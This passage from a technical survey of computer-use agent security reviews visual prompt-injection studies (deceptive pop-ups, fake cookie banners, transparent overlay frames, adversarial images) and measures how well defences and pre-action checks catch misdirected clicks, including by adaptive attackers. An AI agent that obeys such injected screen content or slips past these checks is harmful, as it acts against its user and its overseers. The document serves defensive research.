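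In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish this effect from an agent following instructions in screen text. In their agent, one model writes the whole plan, with all its branches, before anything on the screen can influence it. A second model looks at the screen and supplies answers, such as whether a cookie banner is visible and where to click. Text on the screen therefore can't add a step to the plan. But the agent can still click an advertisement made to look like a cookie pop-up, because the plan already includes closing such pop-ups. The click then takes the agent to a site the attacker chose.

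*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, uses routine-looking pop-ups on copies of pages from ten real websites. The pop-ups ask the visitor to sign in, confirm that they are human or allow notifications. The button is real, but the request only appears to come from the website, and the harmful destination is visible only in the page's code. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the attacker's file, typed into the attacker's sign-in page or granted a permission.

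The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without defences, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs with an agent that had only screenshots and in 89.3% with one that also had a list of the page's interactive elements. The list included each element's role and label but not the address it led to. A button marked "Continue" was correctly listed as "Continue", so perfect element detection and OCR would have made no difference.

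Pages that had worked against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked against two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Those models have 12 and 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest commercial agents.

### Screen text taken as an instruction

In an older test of this effect, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, inserted pop-ups containing an instruction to click them. When a pop-up was present, agents clicked it 86% of the time on average across five leading models of 2024. For agents using numbered marks on OSWorld, the rate ranged from 89% to 95%, so the marks offered no protection.

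The pop-ups' text caused most of the clicks. With GPT-4 Turbo and numbered marks, the click rate fell from 91.8% to 3.7% when the pop-ups were blank. In these tests, the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the same agent clicked 34.4% of the time.

Newer models resist this kind of attack much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with both screenshots and the accessibility tree. Hand-written attacks succeeded in none of 140 multistep attempts. In a separate test of attacks shown in the image, the agents attempted the harmful action in 1 of 30 cases with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with malicious text in the page content. Most of those five attempts stopped at a login page.

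These samples are small, so one case in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. An automated search for more effective wording also failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries per case. Saban cautions that an attacker with more resources might succeed.

Saban's low rates are compatible with the rate of about 90% that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found, because the models differ in strength and the newer pop-ups contain no openly harmful request. Neither study shows how the strongest current models handle a routine-looking pop-up with a harmful link behind it.

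*MIRAGE* (2026) tested phone agents with malicious text placed where an app shows content from its users. All five agents were vulnerable. The most realistic-looking attacks were not reliably the most successful, so rejecting odd-looking content would not be enough. The study tested a single action on each screenshot and did not run a matching test on clean screens, so ordinary errors may account for some of the failures.

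An image can have a similar effect without any readable text. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that combined OmniParser with Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model that is now old. The attacker knew the model's weights and controlled an image covering about a seventh of the screenshot, either a wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. The altered image looked harmless to people but caused the agent to output a program that overloaded the computer's memory or opened an unwanted website.

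The researchers designed the attack to mislead the model while leaving OmniParser's output, including every label, unchanged. On requests and screens they hadn't used to prepare the picture, the attack succeeded every time at the model's least random setting and 75% to 90% of the time at the most random one. Replacing OmniParser with another parser reduced the success rate at the least random setting to between 40% and 98%. The attack did not work well on a version of Llama that the researchers hadn't prepared it for.

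### What a second source can expose

A second source, such as the accessibility tree or the page's code, helps only if the deception creates a difference between the two.

| Deception | What could expose it | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| False caption on "Delete account" | The native name | The application supplies a false name too |
| Picture of a button in an advertisement | A tree that lists an image or an outside link | The advertisement's code describes it as a genuine button |
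| Routine pop-up with a harmful link | The link's address | The address is unfamiliar but looks harmless |
| Transparent frame over a real button | The page's code or hit-testing | Only the screenshot is available |
| Text that the agent obeys | Neither source, because both contain the same text | Always |
| Altered picture that leaves the labels correct | Neither source, because no label is wrong | Always |

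Software can read the link's address without relying on the browser's own code. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* describes a system that reads it from the accessibility interface on Linux. However, the accessibility tree can contain a placeholder for a pop-up without the pop-up itself, so a mismatch between the tree and the screen may be an ordinary fault rather than deception.

Foerster and colleagues examined cases in which a screenshot and the page's code agree because the attacker controls both. When they compared the two, a fake cookie pop-up could pass because the advertiser also writes the advertisement's code. Checking the link was not enough either, since it could lead through a harmless site to the attacker's. They also considered asking an independent model to confirm the first model's answer, but an altered image could make the first model return an explanation and a position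 that seemed to fit the request, giving the second model little basis for rejecting them.

A deceptive application has even more control than an advertisement, because it supplies everything in both its window and its accessibility tree. If the button at (560, 620) is labeled "Save draft" in both, the match is not evidence of what the button does.

The accessibility tree can make an attack more effective. In the pop-up experiments, Zhang, Yu and Yang put the attacker's message in both the pop-up's pixels and its accessibility description. Emptying the description reduced GPT-4 Turbo's click rate from 91.8% to 68.1%. The tree can also contain text that doesn't appear on screen. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) notes that agents using only screenshots are immune to attacks confined to this hidden text, so adding the tree as a second source also gives an attacker another way to reach the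 agent.

Some deceptive elements don't appear in a screenshot. *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes a transparent frame that lies over visible content and intercepts clicks, like an invisible advertisement. If such a frame covered a "Save draft" button, a parser would label the button correctly from the screenshot, but a click on it would go to the frame.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) found that notification banners on a common Linux desktop are visible in screenshots but missing from the system's list of windows. A check that treated everything outside that list as fake would flag genuine notifications.

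### Defences and their costs

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested defences against fixed pop-ups, then against an attacker who could revise each page after seeing how the defence responded, up to a limit of ten versions including the original. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded for four of these defences.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, revised | With element list, fixed | With element list, revised |
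|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a model that classifies pages as malicious or harmless | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, which examines image patterns and OCR text | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the agent's prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

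SnapGuard's good results on the fixed pages were partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in many of the screenshots happened to trigger.

On pages that were either clean or had an ordinary cookie banner, DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the agent that had an element list and in 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. The other detectors raised none on these pages.

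The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which cut the attack's success rate to 0% for both agents. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot agent and 76.7% with the other, compared with 1.1% before retraining. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The comparison also uses the fixed pages, so the 0% is little evidence of how the new detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

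Wu, Shah and colleagues tested defences against false captions. Telling GPT-4o to trust the image over the text made no difference, and having it paraphrase the untrusted text reduced the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Captioning each image again with GPT-4o, and replacing any caption that disagreed, brought the rate close to zero. However, an attacker could target the new captions too. GPT-4o's captions had carried the attacker's message 38% of the time, which the researchers give as the upper limit on success against this defence. The defence also requires many calls to the model, because each image needs its own call and 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

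Warnings in the prompt did little against the 2024 pop-ups. When the prompt told the GPT-4 Turbo agent with numbered marks to ignore pop-ups, its click rate was still 93.4%. A stronger warning, which also warned about instructions to click, reduced the rate to 72.3%, but the agent completed only 24% of its tasks, compared with 52% without an attack. Zhang, Yu and Yang point out that such a warning could also make an agent ignore useful instructions.

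Foerster and colleagues' fixed plan gives a firmer guarantee against deceptive screen text, but it makes the agent less capable. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld.

A different defence compares the screen just before a click with the screenshot the agent used. The system in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside a patch around the target have changed, and checks the patch separately. Normal activity on a clean Ubuntu desktop changed less than 0.05% of pixels per second, while a fake banner in the corner changed 1.1%. Small changes can still go undetected. For example, replacing a 100 × 40 pixel button outside the patch on a 1,920 × 1,080 screen would change at most 0.19% of the pixels. A page with a playing video would probably exceed the limit constantly, so the agent could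 hardly click anything on it.

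## Whether a security check can rely on reconstructed labels

A policy check starts with a point on the screen and has to reach a decision about an effect. For the click at (560, 620), the reasoning has four steps:

1. The click will land on a particular element.
2. That element's label is "Delete account".
3. Pressing a control with that label deletes the account.
4. The policy doesn't let the agent delete an account without the user's permission.

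One false step is enough to make the decision wrong, and each can fail with either kind of label.

| Step | Failure with a reconstructed label | Failure with a native label |
|---|---|---|
| Element | no box at the point, or a neighbour's box that is too wide | no entry, a stale entry or the whole pane |
| Label | misread text or a wrong caption | an empty or false name |
| Effect | the button does something its label doesn't suggest | the same |
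| Policy | no rule covers the wording, or the user did ask for the deletion | the same |

Better parsing helps only with the first two steps.

### What a correct label leaves open

An application supplies its own native labels, so a label can misstate what a button does even when it matches the button's visible text.

Accurate labels can also leave out information that a security check needs. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for phone agents that turns the user's request into a logical rule. For a request to book tickets for film M at 7 pm, the rule allows the booking only if the chosen film is M and the chosen time is 7 pm. The correct button label, "Book", gives neither the film nor the time, so a parser would also have to read them elsewhere on the screen and connect them to the button.

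*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to identify what a control does without relying on its name. While an Android app is in development, the paper's tools find the code that runs when someone presses each control, then trace what that code calls. Pressing "Delete account" leads to the code that deletes the account, whatever the button is called. This is much better evidence of an effect than a label, but it requires the app's source code and a native identifier that links the button to that code, and a screenshot contains neither.

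The last step depends on the user's request as well as the screen. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete only files in the designated folders, while an agent removing a particular file may delete it only if the user named it. The check may therefore have to allow the same "Delete" button for one request and block it for another. A list of forbidden words can't make this distinction, and it would also miss a button that says "Remove my profile".

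### Changes between the screenshot and the click

A label that was correct for the screenshot can be wrong by the time the agent clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click in ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

This can go wrong without an attacker. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load over the place an agent has already decided to click. The click then opens the advertisement. They distinguish three kinds of change:

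- **Layout:** a pop-up or late-loading content moves or covers the target.
- **Data:** a price or balance changes while the button stays the same.
- **Expiry:** a one-time code or session runs out, although the page may look much as it did before.

Only a layout change can put a different element under the click, but other changes can affect what the click does. For example, if a price rises while the agent is deciding, the "Confirm" button's box, name and role are still correct, but the purchase may exceed the user's budget.

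The usual defence is to look again just before the click. Jiang and colleagues' system records changes to the page's code and layout while the agent plans, and cancels the action if any change could affect it. This shortens the dangerous period from seconds to about a tenth of a second, but doesn't remove it.

The desktop defence in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* compares pixels and the list of open windows instead. With Claude, it cancelled the click in all 180 trials in which a window or banner appeared after the screenshot. Half of these trials used corner banners or dialogs that hadn't diverted any clicks in undefended tests, so the other 90 are more meaningful. Without the defence, a full-screen window had captured 30 of 45 clicks, and a hidden window raised over the target all 45.

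The defence didn't cancel any clicks in 30 ordinary runs, though that sample is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 12%. It failed when the attacker put a transparent layer over a web page's "Place Order" button. The only cancellation in 45 trials came from an unrelated animation. The layer didn't change the pixels, so parsing the screen again wouldn't detect it either. The attacker in these tests could already run programs on the user's desktop, which is far more access than an advertiser has.

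Operating systems have a similar problem with files. If a program checks a file by name and opens it later, an attacker can substitute another file in between, so careful programs keep a reference to the file itself. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) applies much the same idea to interfaces by storing a reference to each native element and matching it to the live element before every action. It does this because a shared label or position in the tree doesn't prove that two elements are the same.

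A screenshot contains no identifier that links a button to the same button in a later screenshot. The "Save draft" buttons in two successive screenshots are only similar groups of pixels, so a check without accessibility data can only compare the images and keep the time between the comparison and the click as short as possible.

### An illustration with 1,000 clicks

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks, 10 of them dangerous, and the security check has only screenshots. The check allows a click if the reconstructed label sounds harmless. If the label sounds dangerous, or if no box contains the click point, the check refers the click to a person.

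The parser finds 84% of elements, and 76% of its captions are right. Assume that the errors are independent, that every wrong caption sounds harmless, and that the policy recognises every dangerous action from a correct label. Then:

dangerous clicks allowed = D × r × (1 − t) × (1 − c)

questions about unmatched harmless clicks = H × (1 − r)

D and H are the numbers of dangerous and harmless clicks, r is the parser's recall, t is the share of buttons whose text is read perfectly, and c is the share of captions that are right.

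| Outcome | Every label is a caption | 75% of buttons have perfectly read text |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous click allowed under a wrong label | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous click, question because of its label | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Dangerous click, question because it has no box | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Harmless click, question because it has no box | 158 | 158 |

These figures are only an illustration because the rates come from different studies. Ben Akouche and colleagues measured the recall on desktop screenshots. Muryn and colleagues got the caption rate by having GPT-4 judge captions of macOS icons, and the share of buttons with text comes from their training data. The share of dangerous clicks is invented.

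The result depends on which buttons are dangerous. If all 10 dangerous clicks were on icons without text, such as bins, the first row of the second column would also be 2.0. The detector might also miss unusual buttons more often than ordinary ones, as it did with the red buttons in Muryn and colleagues' tests.

Recall alone is a poor measure of how safe this check is. With OmniParser's recall of 65.1% and the same captions, the check would ask about more unmatched harmless clicks, 346 in total, but would allow fewer dangerous clicks, 1.6 instead of 2.0. This is because a detector with lower recall leaves more clicks without a label, and the check asks about all of them. The result holds only if no neighbour's box covers the missed button.

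The person answering the questions can also make mistakes. Only about 1 in 100 questions about unmatched clicks concerns a dangerous click, and Gong and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve actions without careful thought. If the person approved half of the 1.6 dangerous clicks that had no box, another 0.8 would go ahead. That is more than the 0.5 that pass under a wrong label when most buttons have text.

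### Checks with published error rates

Three recent studies tested checks that examine interface actions before they happen. Gong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use descriptions from the application or from people. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses pixels.

| Check | What it examines | Test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, He and colleagues | the image at the click and the agent's stated reason | 1,040 simulated clicks in professional software | 12.6% of wrong clicks | 11.2% of correct clicks |
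| Gong and colleagues | the native identifier at the click | simulated Android actions that conflict with the user's request | 1.2% of actions | no rate per click; task success fell by less than 5% |
| Lee and colleagues | app states that people defined by hand | 300 Android instructions, half of which didn't match the actions | 0.7% of mismatched cases | 2.7% of matching cases |

The rows aren't comparable because the tests count different things. In the first row, a wrong click is any click on the wrong element, harmful or not.

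Liu, He and colleagues crop the screenshot around the click and compare the crop with stored images of controls that the agent may and may not press. They also compare the agent's written reason for the click with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the main design, the program blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so speed is not an obstacle.

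The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than it appears from the test, because three quarters of the test clicks were wrong, while a good agent's clicks are mostly right. If 10 in 1,000 clicks were wrong, the test's rates would produce about 9 correct alarms and 111 false ones.

The image comparison also detected none of the dangerous cases in 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", because the buttons looked the same in the safe versions. Checking the agent's stated reasons caught all of them, but those reasons openly described harmful acts such as sending stolen keys. An agent that mistakes "Delete account" for "Save draft" will instead say that it is saving the user's changes. OCR might catch that mistake, since the words on the two buttons differ, but it couldn't distinguish a harmful "Send" from a harmless one.

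In a smaller test, Liu, He and colleagues recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks. Their check blocked all seven harmful actions, but it also blocked two of the six safe ones, a legitimate "Send" and a deletion the user had requested. They consider these two errors unavoidable for a check that examines one button at a time. Only one of the seven harmful actions involved an agent clicking something other than what it intended. In the other six, the button itself looked dangerous.

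The stored examples also have to suit the software. When Liu, He and colleagues compared OS-Harm's instructions with harmful examples from another benchmark, the text comparison flagged every safe instruction.

Gong and colleagues' much lower miss rate depends on strong assumptions. They trust the application and the operating system, and they need the app's code to write the policies, about 150 per app in the Android test. Most of the work happens before the agent runs. When the agent clicks, the program finds the native element at those coordinates and looks up the policy for its identifier. If no policy fits, the program can ask the user or have the agent plan again. A screen parser could supply a box and a name for the lookup, but not the identifier.

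Lee and colleagues' percentages correspond to one miss in 150 cases and four false alarms in 150. Their design relies on developers to declare the app's important states and to report what each press will change before the change happens. They had no access to the code of the commercial apps they tested, so they annotated the screens by hand. The result therefore shows how well a logical check can work when its description of the screen is nearly perfect.

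They also considered having a language model infer the states from the screen. They warned that its mistakes could make the check unreliable, but didn't measure how unreliable. As a separate comparison, they had GPT-4o review each action before it happened, and its false-alarm rate was 60% on the more complex tasks. GPT-4o is an older model, so a current one may do better.

Lee and colleagues' design is less suitable for security because the agent itself marks which actions are critical, and the check strictly blocks only those. For other actions, the check gives a warning, and the agent can proceed by retrying. An agent that thinks it is pressing "Save draft" has no reason to mark the click as critical.

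*AC4A* (2026) describes a system that acts before a browser agent receives the page. A configuration file links page elements to the data they affect, and the system covers any element the agent has no permission to use. In the paper's example of a game's website, an agent with read permission can see the list of past games, but dark boxes cover the delete buttons.

The same approach would be risky with a screen parser alone. If the parser missed "Delete account", the button would stay uncovered unless the program also covered everything it couldn't identify.

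None of these studies runs the same policy check with both native and reconstructed labels. The check by Liu, He and colleagues goes straight from an image to a decision without producing a label. In the macOS comparison by Muryn and colleagues, reconstructed labels helped GPT-4 choose the right element more often, but that comparison tested an agent rather than a check.

### Permitting, blocking, asking and logging

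How much a wrong label matters depends on how the check uses it. The table includes checks that permit, which allow only actions whose labels are on an approved list, and checks that block, which stop only actions whose labels are on a forbidden list.

| Use | Harmless label on a dangerous control | Dangerous label on a harmless control | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | the action goes ahead | the action waits or fails | the action waits or fails |
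| Block | the action goes ahead | the action fails | the action goes ahead |
| Ask a person | no question, or a misleading one | an unnecessary question | a question without a name |
| Log | a wrong record | a wrong record | an incomplete record |

Permitting an action requires the strongest evidence, because every step in linking the point on the screen to the action's effect has to be right. A caption is weak evidence, since wrong captions often sound harmless. Text that exactly matches an approved button in a familiar application is better evidence.

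A security check can use reconstructed labels to block clicks. If OCR reads "Delete account", stopping the click is sensible even if the reading is occasionally wrong. But a forbidden list is poor protection on its own, because it allows clicks on every control the parser misses. In the 1,000-click illustration, a check that only blocked and never asked the user would allow 3.6 of the 10 dangerous clicks if every label were a caption, and 2.1 if most buttons had text.

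Asking the user to approve a click works better if they don't have to rely on the label. Suppose the parser labels a "Delete account" button "Save draft". If the prompt shows only "The agent wants to click Save draft", the user gets the wrong label too. If it also includes the screenshot with the click point marked, a sighted user can read the button and correct the mistake. A blind user would have only the label, so the prompt should include whether it came from the application or the parser.

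The number of questions also depends on which stages of an action need the user's confirmation. Liu and colleagues, who built Tactile, divide high-risk actions such as sending a message into four stages: finding the target, drafting, verifying and submitting. A check could prompt the user only once, before submission, but it would still have to recognise the button that submits.

Errors in reconstructed labels matter least in logging, because an investigator can correct them later. Even a rough caption makes it easier to search thousands of clicks. But the log also needs the original screenshot, which the check should capture directly from the display. Liu, He and colleagues point out that if someone tampers with the agent's software so that it alters screenshots, a log containing only the altered images will look consistent.

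The click itself provides little further evidence. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) notes that a misdirected click is a valid system action and often looks like a legitimate one. A log also can't restore an account that a misdirected click has deleted.

### Some label or none

The case for reconstructed labels is strongest where the application provides no other labels, as with a canvas or a remote desktop. Without labels, a check could allow all 1,000 clicks in the illustration, including the 10 dangerous ones, or require confirmation for all 1,000. With a parser, it would allow between 0.5 and 2 dangerous clicks and require fewer than 170 confirmations. Even if the borrowed rates are quite inaccurate, that is a large improvement on both alternatives.

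One objection is that the check may create false assurance. People may forget that some of its labels are guesses, and an organisation may give the agent more access because a check is in place. If the agent then attempted 50 dangerous clicks instead of 10, the caption-only check would allow about 10 of them, as many as would have gone through with the original access and no check.

Recording the source of each label helps with this if the policy uses that record. For instance, the check could allow a click on "Save draft" when the name comes from clear text on the button, but require confirmation when it comes from a caption. This would mean more confirmation requests, since many harmless icons have only captions. An organisation could reduce these requests by having someone label the common icons in its main applications in advance.

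The risk from attacks is harder to estimate, because the illustration assumes that errors fall at random. An attacker only needs the parser to be wrong about the one button that matters, so the average error rate of 24% is a poor guide to that risk.

One option is to let a reconstructed label make the check stricter but never more lenient. Suppose the accessibility tree contains only the "Account" pane at (560, 620), so the check would normally prompt the user. If the parser finds "Save draft" there, the check still prompts the user. If the tree lists "Save draft" and the parser reads "Delete account", the check prompts the user when it otherwise wouldn't have. An attacker who fools the parser can then cause unnecessary prompts or remove the extra protection, but can't make the check weaker than it was without the parser.

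The drawback is that the parser no longer reduces the number of questions the user has to answer. In a canvas application with no native labels, the check would again ask the user about all 1,000 clicks. A reasonable compromise is to let reconstructed labels permit actions in applications where strangers can't put content on the screen and the worst mistake is easy to undo, and to apply the stricter rule everywhere else.

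For the most serious actions, an organisation can also avoid depending on labels. If the server blocks deletions from the account the agent uses to sign in to the profile application, a click on "Delete account" will fail however the parser labelled the button.
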